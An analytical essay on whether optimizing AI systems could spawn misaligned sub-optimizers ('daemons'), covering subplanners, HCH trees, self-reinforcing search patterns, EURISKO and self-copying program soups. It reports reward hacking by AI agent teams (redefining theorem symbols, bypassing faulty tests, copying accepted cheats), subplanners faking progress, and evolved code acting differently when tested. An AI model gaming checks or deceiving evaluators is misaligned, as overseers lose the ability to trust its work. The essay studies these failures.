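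One test of the method used an imaginary travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four features for each recommendation, and the imitator starts with about half a million models of the employee's habits. With $\alpha$ set at $10^{-14}$, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, over 20 runs of 32,768 steps. By the stated frequencies, the clients needed a recommendation in three steps out of eight, so it asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. No client quit. At one point the leading models gave one combination of features probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

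The proven bound is far worse than this. Since $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, the bound grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/w$. If the true model is a program of 1,000 bits, $w$ is about $2^{-1000}$, and with $\alpha$ at a hundredth of that, the bound has more than 1,200 digits. In the travel agency, if all the models start with equal weight, the bound is more than $10^{50}$, but the sum it limits could hardly have exceeded 500 in the runs. The true figure may therefore be manageable even where the proof doesn't guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues did not know whether a better bound was possible, but they suggested that watching the demonstrator for a period first could raise the true model's weight considerably. This would not help much against manipulators who imitate the demonstrator perfectly during that period.

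The leading group can also be very large, since the only guaranteed limit on its size is $1/\alpha$. If manipulators start 100 bits ahead of the truth, $\alpha$ must be smaller than $2^{-100}$ for the guarantee to hold, and the group may then contain more models than any computer could run. The method further assumes that one of the models is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic, and that they have no general advice on how to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$.

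In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (November 2025), Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments that an advanced AI trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including Christiano's, which they call the "Cartesian Demon Argument". Their conclusion is about systems that imitate people, but a superintelligence would also have to predict the results of experiments, the behavior of rivals and the long-term effects of its own plans. For most of these, there is no demonstrator to ask.

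The AI could still use the consensus rule if, instead of asking for help, it ran an experiment or chose an option that every leading hypothesis predicts will turn out acceptably. Before starting a large chemical plant, for example, it could build a small one and see which hypothesis was right. This is a good safeguard when the disputed prediction is easy to test. When the hypotheses disagree about something that can happen only once, the AI has to decide whether to give up the plan, and a manipulator who wanted the plan abandoned would only need to disagree.

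## Searching over plans and handing out subgoals

An AI chooses what to do by thinking of possible plans, using its beliefs about the world to predict where each would lead, and keeping the one with the best predicted result. Carrying out a plan can create a new optimizer, although plans seem safer to search over than programs because a plan is usually just a list of steps, which cannot search for anything. An AI with a large task will also probably divide the planning among smaller planners that have narrower goals.

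### Bad plans, plans that build agents, and subplanners

Suppose an AI is building a house for a family, and its goal is for them to have a good home for as long as they live there. Its planning could go wrong in several ways that discussions of daemons often fail to distinguish.

The AI might choose a bad plan. Perhaps it compared designs by their cost over the first ten years, and the cheapest one uses untreated timber that starts to rot in the twelfth year. This could be a disaster for the family, but nothing in the plan is working against the AI. If the AI notices the mistake in time, it can order different timber without resistance.

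It might instead choose a plan that includes building an agent, such as a purchasing program that watches timber prices, negotiates with suppliers, signs contracts and rents storage. The AI scored the plan by the house it would produce, but when the house is finished, the program still exists and is still trying to get cheap timber.

The AI might also give part of the planning to a subplanner. Demski and Garrabrant describe a house-building agent with a subsystem that optimizes only the stairs. If the floors are 2.8 meters apart, an ordinary straight staircase with 15 rises and treads 25 centimeters deep is 3.5 meters long. A subplanner designed to make the stairs as gentle as possible might choose 20 rises and treads 35 centimeters deep, which would make the staircase almost 6.7 meters long. In a house 8 meters deep, it would take up most of the depth and leave less room for everything else.

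Only the purchasing program and the stair planner could be daemons, because only they search using a criterion that differs from the AI's. The rotting timber is a plain case of Goodhart's law, and the AI can correct it by scoring plans better. Better scoring would not be enough if a purchasing program were already running and had signed contracts for the next five years.

### Why good plans may contain agents

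A search over plans can select ones that build agents simply because those plans work; it needs no special preference for agents. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes planning that starts from a desired outcome and works backward through the events that would bring it about until it reaches an action to take now. Anything that chooses its actions by their expected results in this way is a "consequentialist". This sense of the word is unrelated to the ethical theory of consequentialism. A chess program that looks many moves ahead is a consequentialist that considers only outcomes on the board.

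The post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* contains an argument that consequentialism is useful for nearly any goal, much as money and power are. If we ranked every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it was to work, most of the plans with any chance would involve consequentialist reasoning and acquiring resources.

Nobody can inspect such a list, but the argument is plausible for tasks with many surprises. A fixed sequence of 500 building steps fails if the timber supplier goes bankrupt at step 40, but a plan that includes someone who can find another supplier may survive. For a task with few surprises, such as fitting a standard staircase, a fixed sequence works about as well.

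However, a plan can rely on a consequentialist that already exists, such as the AI itself. The step "If the supplier goes bankrupt, think again" uses the AI's own planning and therefore its own goals. A new agent is worth building mainly when the AI cannot attend to the problem itself, perhaps because the agent will be far away or must make thousands of small decisions with little compute. The AI would also find the agent hardest to supervise in these cases. A sound AI would presumably check the new agent's goals before building it. It could still go wrong if the plan describes the agent only by its function, like "something that keeps timber costs low", and doesn't specify what the agent will do once costs are low.

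Bostrom's discussion of tool AI in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* describes two places where software that searches for solutions could go wrong. The first is the solution itself, because a powerful search may return something that meets the user's criterion in a way that nobody wanted. Having the tool only display its answer may not help much, because the user could carry out a plan without seeing what is wrong with it.

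The other place is the operation of the search, as in the earlier example of software that plans to acquire more computers and eliminate anyone who could interrupt it. Such software would evaluate search methods only by how likely they were to produce an answer in the time allowed.

Both are bad plans in the sense used above. An AI with sound goals would be much less likely to make the first mistake, but the second is harder to rule out. Even such an AI may have a component that divides computing time among its searches. To save time, this component may consider only whether an answer will arrive by the deadline. It would then be a subplanner with a narrow goal and control over the computing power the AI needs for its own checks. Bostrom's scenario could therefore occur inside a system whose overall goal is sound.

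### How subgoals come apart from the goal

An AI has good reasons to create subplanners. Demski and Garrabrant explain, under the headings of subgoals, pointers and search, how an agent comes to have parts that work against each other.

Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to solve it. If a house involves 20 design choices with ten options each, there are $10^{20}$ possible designs. If the choices are independent, the AI can make them one at a time and compare only 200 options. But they are not fully independent, since more floor space for the stairs leaves less for the rooms beside them. A subgoal should therefore refer back to the main goal, so that the stair planner looks for stairs that are good for this house. The surest way to achieve this would be to give the stair planner the entire goal of building a good house, but it would then be a second house-builder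 inside the first, and the AI would have saved no work.

The stair planner needs a pointer, something smaller than the main goal that still directs it toward that goal. It can't wait twenty years to learn whether the family liked the stairs, so it might use the AI's prediction of how much they will like them. Once it is optimizing a prediction, it benefits from anything that raises the prediction, including things that don't improve the stairs. The instruction "do X" then becomes, in effect, "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent could prevent this when the subsystem is too small to contain the whole goal.

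We can see why one turns into the other with a small model. Suppose the AI's score for the stairs is

$$S = 10\sqrt{e} + c\,h,$$

where $e$ is the number of hours that the subplanner spends on improving the design, $h$ is the number it spends on making the design look better than it is, and $c$ is the number of points it gains from each hour of the latter. Real improvements have diminishing returns, so after $e$ hours another hour of design work adds only about $5/\sqrt{e}$ points.

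If $c$ is 2, design work is the better use of time until $e$ reaches 6.25. A subplanner with 10 hours spends 6.25 of them on the stairs and 3.75 on appearances. With 100 hours, it still spends 6.25 on the stairs and the other 93.75 on appearances. But if the AI checks the work well enough to reduce $c$ to 0.2, design work is the better use of time until $e$ reaches 625, so a subplanner with 100 hours spends them all on the stairs.

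The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The subplanner keeps the same goal throughout, but its behavior changes because it runs out of easy ways to make real progress. A subplanner might therefore do honest work on small jobs and mostly deceptive work on large ones, without planning a treacherous turn. Giving it more computing power could make this worse unless the AI also puts more resources into checking.

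Demski and Garrabrant discuss this balance as "robustness to relative scale", which a design has if it does not depend on the agent's parts being similarly powerful. Their example of a design without it is the generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other and training can fail if one gets too strong. They advise that an agent should not rely on outsmarting its own parts unless there is a strong explanation of why it always can. A superintelligence supervising a stair planner meets this condition, since it is vastly more capable and can read the planner's code. The condition is harder to meet if the superintelligence gives most of its computing power to a subplanner because the subgoal, such as designing a new kind of reactor, is nearly as hard as the whole task.

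Demski and Garrabrant think that misaligned subsystems might not be very hard to avoid when people design the subsystems, or when an AI sets them up deliberately and knows how to delegate. But once the AI has split the problem up as far as it knows how, it has to search by trying things and seeing what works. It may then find a subplanner with whatever goal happened to give good results. In another of their examples, a process looking for good pizza may find something that enjoys kneading dough.

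An obvious precaution is to search over staircase designs and never create anything that cares about stairs. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough, since a sufficiently powerful search may still find optimizers, which have an incentive to act as agents. Their doubt seems overstated for stairs, because a drawing of a staircase cannot have goals. It is more convincing for a subgoal such as keeping the building site supplied for a year, which a drawing could not achieve and for which the best solution may well be something that plans.

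### Whether a sensible planner would fool itself

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to a model of planning that these arguments often assume. In this model, an AI considers every possible plan, a "grader" scores each one, and the AI carries out the highest-scoring plan. Such an AI would be looking for plans that fool the grader, because those plans score highest.

Even random grading errors become a problem when a search picks the best-looking of many plans, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. If all plans are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the best-looking of five plans will seem better than it is by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. If a plan exploits a flaw in the grader, its grade could be too high by far more than a bell curve would suggest.

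Turner argues that sensible agents do not plan like this. A mother who wants her son to work hard at school could make him care about what she would evaluate as hard work, or make him care about working hard. If he cares about her evaluation, he gains from any trick that would impress her, so she has to see through every trick he can think of. If he cares about working hard, he has no use for tricks. When he expects his friends' talk about video games to distract him in class, he walks away because he would learn less if he were distracted.

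Similarly, an AI that wants to make diamonds chooses what to think about according to what it wants. It might consider simulating a hostile superintelligence that would persuade it to adopt some terrible plan, but it can predict that this would not lead to many diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing process instead. Turner claims only that the AI would not go looking for ways to fool itself. He accepts that it can make mistakes, and that somebody could still fool it by deliberately feeding it misleading information.

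Critics replied that an AI gains no safety just by considering three plans instead of all possible plans. Three random plans for curing cancer would be useless, so if the three are any good, whatever generated them must already have done most of the selecting, and it could have selected for the wrong thing. Critics also replied that giving an AI the right values may be just as hard as building a grader that it cannot fool. A developer who accidentally rewards an AI for pictures of diamonds may end up with an AI that wants pictures. The difficulty of giving an AI the right values is a serious problem for Turner's proposal as a way to build safe AI, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence whose goals we have assumed to be sound. Turner's objection is therefore stronger here than in the debate where it first appeared.

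The most interesting reply applies even to an AI with sound values. An AI that runs a huge number of diamond factories discovers a way to save energy that leaves some impurities in the stones. Even a 0.001% saving is worth a lot at this scale, so the AI has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. No part of the AI wants to be fooled, but the methods that save the most energy will tend to produce stones that only just qualify. An ordinary search for savings therefore keeps leading the AI to the cases where its concept of a diamond is least reliable. The AI in the house example might have the same problem with each cheaper material it considers. This would make bad plans more likely, though it wouldn't create a daemon.

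Turner's argument gives good reason to doubt that a sound superintelligence would seek out its own deception, but it is less reassuring about subplanners. Even if the AI plans as sensibly as Turner hopes, a stair planner that works for the AI's approval is in the same position as the boy who works for his mother's. An AI that understood the argument would try to make the stair planner care about stairs in houses rather than approval. To do that, it would need to specify that concern without passing on the whole goal, which is the problem of pointers again.

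### Large trees of deliberation

A superintelligence could avoid narrow subplanners by delegating only to copies of itself, which would have all of its goals. Christiano has studied an idealized version of this called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from copies of that person, who can in turn consult further copies. A tree with ten levels in which everyone above the bottom consults ten others has 1,111,111,111 participants, and the ideal version has no limit on its size.

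Christiano worried that a tree like this could come to contain consequentialists with goals that none of the participants had. The participants read each other's answers and decide what to pass on, so some ideas spread further than others. In a tree of $10^{100}$ people, this selection might be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. Suppose somebody near the bottom ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each person who reads it sends it one level higher, whether or not it is true.

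With a billion people at the bottom of the ten-level tree, the message that reaches the top could be the most persuasive of a billion, which is about 30 bits of selection. A persuasive message is not an optimizer by itself, but it would become part of one if its readers began planning how to spread it, for instance by rewriting it to suit the next reader. Together, the readers would then be steering toward something that none of them had originally wanted.

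Good intentions are only a partial defense. Suppose the house-building AI asks a thousand copies of itself to review the plans, and one wrongly concludes that the ground is unstable and urges every reviewer to warn the others. The reviewers care about the family, so they pass the warning on. Because they are copies, an argument that misleads one is likely to mislead them all. But each of them would also want to correct the mistake, and a false alarm about the ground is far from being a daemon. A goal that exists only in the pattern of messages seems more fragile than a mind that somebody designed or selected. One participant in a later discussion compared such patterns to attractors in a dynamical system, which a change in the system's parameters can remove.

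Christiano proposed that the tree check its own reasoning. A filter searches for the best argument that a piece of deliberation has gone wrong, and the tree then uses that argument to decide whether to reject the deliberation. The filter runs this check three times and takes a majority vote. If each check fails independently with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with a probability of about $3p^2$, or 3 in ten billion when $p$ is one in 100,000. But the checks are not independent if an argument is good at misleading whoever reads it, and the tree selects for such arguments.

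The AI could also limit what the copies can tell each other, as Dai suggested for internal agents in the 2003 message. If a reviewer can only answer yes or no when asked whether a 3.5-meter staircase fits, it cannot pass on a persuasive argument. But it also cannot report an unexpected problem, such as a water pipe where the stairs should go.

### Cheating in teams of AI agents

AI agents working in teams have already shifted from doing a task to passing the check on it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs in September 2026. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem to turn an unproven conjecture into a trivially true statement, which the checker accepted. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent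 ones while looking for good techniques. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that, in other incidents, agents that picked up bad behavior from a message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

Controlled experiments can separate these explanations better. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions told it not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent was honest if it submitted correct code that failed the test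 or reported the fault, and cheated if it broke the rule to make its code pass.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16 agents with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and without the sentence. This is fairly direct evidence that telling an agent how its work will be judged can shift it from doing the task toward satisfying the judge.

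Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents cheated much less often when the cheat they saw was marked as rejected, but many still did. In one experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration of how to pass. The demonstration would explain why some agents copied rejected cheats.

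Seeing an accepted cheat increased cheating in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Working in a team therefore does not inevitably produce this tendency, and a superintelligence with sound goals might have subplanners that behave as Claude did.

Honest agents could help if they spoke up in time. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabeled, and 82% did when the record labeled it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabeled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was one cheater and no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. This suggests that an AI that assigns subgoals should hear objections before it accepts a subplanner's work.

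Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, the final share of agents who cheated was 12%.

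These results concern the spread of a behavior, not the creation of a daemon. The agents were released models with fixed parameters, so their ability to plan and write a cheat came from training, and no search in the experiments produced a new optimizer. The agents read each other's work but did not assign each other subgoals. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

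The follow-up tests give some idea of how long the change lasted. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The change seems to have depended mostly on what the agents could see at the time, and most of it disappeared when the conversation ended.

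## Patterns that exploit an imperfect search

Most of the candidates considered so far win a search by scoring well on its test. But a pattern can also persist without scoring well if it influences where the search goes next. For example, readers in Christiano's tree of copies pass on the persuasive message whether or not it answers the question. In 2020 John Wentworth proposed a general mechanism for such cases. The mechanism depends on how a system searches rather than on its goals, so it is relevant even to a superintelligence whose goals are sound.

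### How a pattern can steer a search

A perfect search would compare every candidate and pick the best, but most real searches start from some candidate, try a few small changes and keep whichever helps. Wentworth pictures this as a ball rolling down a hilly landscape where lower ground means better solutions. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can keep it out of a deep valley next to its path.

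Suppose the landscape also contains ridges, and some of them deflect the ball toward places where the same ridge is taller. A taller ridge steers the ball more firmly, which takes it to places where the ridge is taller still. If two ridges push in different directions, the ball follows the one that pushes harder. After a long descent, the ball will probably be following a ridge that steers it very effectively.

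A second selection process has then started inside the first. The original search selects for low ground, while the new process selects for whatever keeps control of the ball. The two often conflict, because a ball at the bottom of a deep valley stops moving and nothing can steer it. A ridge that slows the descent keeps its influence for longer.

Wentworth calls such patterns "demons" even when they aren't intelligent. A ridge doesn't search for anything, so it is not a daemon in the sense of an optimizer with its own goal, and "self-reinforcing pattern" is a more accurate name.

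A superintelligence would search far better than a ball rolling downhill. It could jump to distant parts of the landscape, or work out from theory where the deep valleys are. But no system could examine every possible program and plan, so a superintelligence would have to do at least some of its searching by improving on what it already has. Its goals determine which solutions count as good, but a local search can still miss those solutions.

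### Chemistry, genes and managers

Wentworth's first example is the chemistry of living things. A mixture of chemicals tends toward states with less free energy, which is roughly the energy available to do work. It gets there through small random changes, but energy barriers often block the way. Sugar, for instance, can sit in a jar for years even though burning it would release a lot of energy. Organisms control which reactions happen by raising and lowering these barriers. In Wentworth's account, some early chemicals happened to change the barriers in a way that produced more of the same chemicals, and life developed from this feedback loop. Cells now store energy that simple chemistry would tend to release.

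Genes provide a second example. Natural selection favors genes that help organisms reproduce, but it relies on each of a parent's gene variants having an equal chance of being passed to a child, and some variants bias the odds. Wentworth mentions genes that cause an excess of males. Such a gene can be on the Y chromosome, as it is in some mice. Fathers pass this chromosome only to sons, so the gene spreads only through sons. A respondent at first objected that females become more valuable to their parents as they become rarer, which should push the ratio back toward equality, but withdrew the objection after realizing that the gene could be on the Y chromosome.

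Suppose that one male in 1,000 carries such a gene, that carriers have only sons, and that all males have equally many children. Carriers then have twice as many sons as other males, so the odds that a male is a carrier double in each generation. After 10 generations, about half of all males carry the gene. After 15, about 97% do, and fewer than 2% of births are female. By then the population is close to extinction, even though the gene spread faster than the alternatives in every generation.

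The third example is a company, which looks for profit by trying out ideas from its staff. But managers decide which ideas to try, and they prefer ones that make them look good. Some of those ideas change how the company evaluates its managers. If a manager persuades the company to judge departments by the number of projects they launch, managers can more easily look good without making money and get the next such change approved.

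These examples show that the mechanism is real, but they are limited evidence about daemons. The managers could already plan before the feedback loop began, and the gene on the Y chromosome never plans anything. Only the chemical case ended with new optimizers, and evolution took an extremely long time to get from the first self-copying chemicals to animals that plan. Wentworth did not claim to know how common such cases are. The loop seems to need a rich search space with enough regularity that a bump that steers the ball well at one point tends to do so farther on. A landscape of pure noise probably wouldn't produce such a loop.

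### The Tessellating Hills model

A forum user soon built a mathematical model of the idea, called Tessellating Hills. It uses gradient descent to minimize the loss

$$L(x) = -x_0 + \varepsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j \cdot \mathrm{splotch}_j(x), \qquad \varepsilon = 0.0025.$$

The search has 17 coordinates, $x_0$ to $x_{16}$, which all start at zero. The term $-x_0$ rewards increases in $x_0$, which is the model's equivalent of rolling downhill. Each $\mathrm{splotch}_j$ is a pattern of hills made from five random waves, and it repeats every $2\pi$ in each direction. The height of its hills is proportional to $x_j$, so doubling $x_7$ makes the hills of $\mathrm{splotch}_7$ twice as high.

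A pattern can reinforce itself. Suppose $\mathrm{splotch}_7$ has a ridge that turns some of the movement along $x_0$ into movement along $x_7$. As $x_7$ grows, the ridge gets higher and diverts more movement. A pattern that does not increase its own coordinate stays weak.

We can estimate when a pattern becomes strong enough to stop the search. The slope of the loss along $x_0$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0} = -1 + \varepsilon \sum_{j=1}^{16} x_j \, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{splotch}_j}{\partial x_0}.$$

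At the start, the sum is zero, so only the $-1$ remains. If one pattern has a slope of 4 at its steepest point, it cancels the $-1$ once its coordinate reaches 100, because $0.0025 \times 100 \times 4 = 1$. Beyond that, there are uphill stretches that the search can't easily cross.

The run lasted 5,000 steps, with some random noise in each. Until about step 2,500, $x_0$ rose steadily and the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself, and several coordinates grew rapidly until step 3,500 and more slowly after that. By step 4,000, the search was stuck in a local valley and made no further progress. Apart from these hills, the loss has no lowest point along $x_0$, so the search still had unlimited room for improvement when it stopped.

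The model's author called it contrived and said it does not show how common such patterns are. Its formula builds in the self-reinforcement by multiplying each pattern by a coordinate that the pattern can push. In a real search, a pattern would have to push the search in a direction that strengthens the pattern. Nobody in the discussion could say how often this would happen.

It is also unclear whether the patterns in the model compete. Another user reran it with a single pattern, so that the result could be drawn as a surface, and raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.10, and the search still got stuck. The model's author worried that this meant selection was unnecessary, then tried other random patterns and found some that did not trap the search, which seemed reassuring. The user who reran the model was not convinced. In one of the exceptions, the ridges lay exactly at right angles to $x_0$, so they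 could not deflect the search sideways, and this alignment becomes very unlikely as the number of dimensions grows. Perhaps the search just gets stuck on the first slanted ridge it meets.

The critic seems to be right about the one-dimensional case. It contains only one pattern, so competition between patterns can't explain why the search stopped. The 16-dimensional case could still involve competition, but the published graphs show a single run, and a snag followed by runaway growth might produce similar graphs. A better test would repeat the run with many sets of random patterns and check whether the most strongly self-reinforcing patterns usually win. Another user tried 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 steps, and the search again appeared to be heading for a stall. This suggests that the effect persists in larger spaces, but it doesn't show whether competition causes it.

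### EURISKO's self-crediting rule

A much older case comes from EURISKO, a working AI program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new concepts in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games. It treated the heuristics as concepts too, so they could modify one another and create new ones. Each concept had a "Worth" between 0 and 1,000, which rose when the concept proved useful and fell when it didn't.

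Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, quickly reached a Worth of 999. He was excited but could not see why it was so valuable. After monitoring it, he found that whenever the program made a conjecture of high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It received credit for other heuristics' work and contributed nothing.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard Lenat put there. He eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes another kind of self-reinforcing heuristic, which did little except trigger itself, trapping the program in an endless loop.

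H59 exploited the search itself, by changing the records that EURISKO used to decide which heuristics to rely on. This differs from a search exploiting a badly written test, as EURISKO did when it won a national war-game tournament in 1981 by finding loopholes in the rules. Under one rule, damage to a ship's crew reduced the number of people to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. In that case, the search found an unintended way to win, which was what its user wanted.

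EURISKO had no separate training and deployment phases. It created H59 while running, kept it, and let it influence its own ratings. In terms of the six links of the daemon argument, EURISKO had selected, run and empowered something that worked against its purpose. But H59 was a fixed rule with no goal, so the links that require an optimizer with a different goal were missing. After Lenat protected the relevant code, H59 could not search for another way to influence its ratings.

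H59 also seems unlikely to have developed into anything more. One respondent to Wentworth guessed that if EURISKO had run forever, it would have remained stuck with this heuristic or something equally mundane. H59's Worth of 999 left almost no room for a better version to outcompete it. Self-reference can also make a pattern destroy itself. In another case from Lenat's paper, EURISKO created a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was one of the first it deleted, which solved the problem.

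### Programs that learn to copy themselves

Copying is the most effective form of self-reinforcement, because one pattern can become thousands. Researchers in artificial life have studied it for decades. In Tierra, a virtual computer built by the ecologist Thomas Ray, programs competed for memory and processing time. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand and then let mutations alter its descendants. Some evolved into parasites, which Ray had not planned. They had lost part of their own copying code and used their neighbors' code instead. Because Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself, it shows how such programs diversify but not how they first appear.

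Later systems started without a hand-written ancestor. Amoeba, the subject of *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (2017), starts from randomly chosen machine instructions and lets programs overwrite one another. The computer scientist John Koza had earlier used random search to find self-copying Lisp programs, then improved them through artificial evolution.

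The best-known recent experiment is by Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs, then repeatedly picked two, joined them end to end, ran the result as a single program and separated the halves again. The programs used a minimal language in which code can overwrite itself, so each program could change its partner. Nothing scored or rewarded the programs.

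Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. In much shorter runs, they took over in only 3 of 1,000, compared with 22% when the researchers planted a self-copying program in the soup, so successful copiers were probably absent from most of the random starting material. Random mutation was unnecessary, since about half of the runs without it also ended in a takeover. The choice of language mattered, however, as no self-copying programs emerged in SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction.

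*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a close parallel with the work of Nils Barricelli, a pioneer of artificial evolution whose self-copying structures also arose from simple local rules, without anyone designing them.

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the original researchers, reject the idea that the interactions between programs were an unusually good way of finding copiers. The 2024 experiment could detect copiers only after they had taken over, so the team built a test for individual programs. It runs a program beside a random partner, takes the resulting copy, runs that beside a new partner, and continues for five generations in several separate chains. A program counts as a self-copier if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied reliably.

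They then compared the soup with methods that involve no interaction at all:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
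| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it is the distance between the start of one program and the start of its partner. Given this number, random sampling needed about a fiftieth as many programs as the soup did. Sampling also needed fewer programs than the soup when each byte had only a 1 in 200 chance of changing per round. The best sampling method then found a copier after 1.9 million programs.

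But sampling could not make the copiers spread, because each program developed on its own. Knierim and colleagues found something similar inside the soup. When they cancelled interactions that combined copied pieces beyond a certain level of complexity, self-copying programs still appeared but did not take over. Even when they forbade all copying, about 40% of runs eventually produced a program capable of copying.

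A search can find a dangerous pattern without giving it influence. A large enough search may come across self-copying programs however carefully it is designed, but they can take over only if running programs can write to the place where the search stores its candidates. In AlphaEvolve, the system decides which programs to copy. An AI that prevented its candidates from changing this decision, as Lenat's protected code did for EURISKO, would block the route by which the self-copying programs took over the soup.

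### Copying in a search that rewards something else

The 2024 soup had no purpose, so nothing in it could work against a purpose. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added one. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes in the machine language of the Z80, an old microprocessor. The programs lived in 32 groups, and each group had a formula to calculate, such as $n^2 + n$. Before two programs could interact, the system tested the first one on three inputs. A program that failed had a 30% chance of going on to the interaction. One that passed had a higher chance, given by

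$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512},$$

where $k$ is the average number of steps it took in the test, 512 is the maximum, and $C$ is a penalty for slowness, normally 0.3.

Programs were not copied for passing the test, so a program that solved its problem but could not copy itself was soon overwritten by one that could. The earliest successful copiers used a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell, because selection for copying worked against selection for correct answers, much as Wentworth's mechanism predicts.

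The conflict ended when a more compact copier, which needed only a few bytes, took over and left the remaining space free for calculation. It also survived mutation better. Its descendants could both copy themselves and solve problems, and the number of solved problems rose well above its earlier level. In 100 runs without the test, the compact copiers still took over, but more slowly. When the researchers disabled the instruction that made compact copying easy, a more complicated copying loop took its place, but consistently only in runs with the test.

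Another control replaced the evolved copying with a built-in command that copied programs exactly. This version solved more of the hard problems. Making programs copy themselves to survive therefore made the search worse at finding good formulas, even after the compact copiers had appeared.

The most interesting result for the daemon argument is that some programs behaved differently while being tested. The system placed the test input, a number from 0 to 15, in a part of the processor called register D. Register D always contained zero during interactions, so any other number there was a sure sign of a test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early if the number was not zero, which reduced their penalty, and to continue with their copying code if it was zero.

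This happened more often when the penalty was higher. With the normal penalty, a correct program that stopped after 50 steps had a 97% chance of interacting, while one that used all 512 steps had a 70% chance. Cicala and colleagues tried values of $C$ up to 0.7, where a correct program that used every step had a 30% chance, no better than one that failed.

These programs gave correct answers in the test and acted differently afterward. This resembled the start of a treacherous turn, but the programs were not concealing anything, and they had no goal that would make it dangerous for them to distinguish tests from real use. They had no representation of a test, only an instruction that depended on one number. The result does show that distinguishing tests from real use can be very easy. It took no planning and only a few bytes of code, because the test differed from real use in a simple and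 consistent way.

### Where a pattern becomes an optimizer

In the replies to Wentworth, one critic objected that creating a self-reinforcing feedback loop is not the same as being an optimizer, and that a convincing account would have to show the patterns deliberately choosing to reinforce themselves. Another respondent asked how a "demon" differs from an ordinary local minimum, a valley where a search stops because every small step leads uphill. A crater can also trap a ball without having any goals.

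Wentworth answered that the process that produces the patterns matters more than the patterns. A crater catches whatever falls into it, whereas in the chemical example many patterns competed and the more effective ones lasted. This competition amounted to a second optimizer with a different objective from the first, and it produced living cells. The second respondent agreed and restated the point as a test of whether anything systematically compares the valleys or the search stops in the first one that is deep enough.

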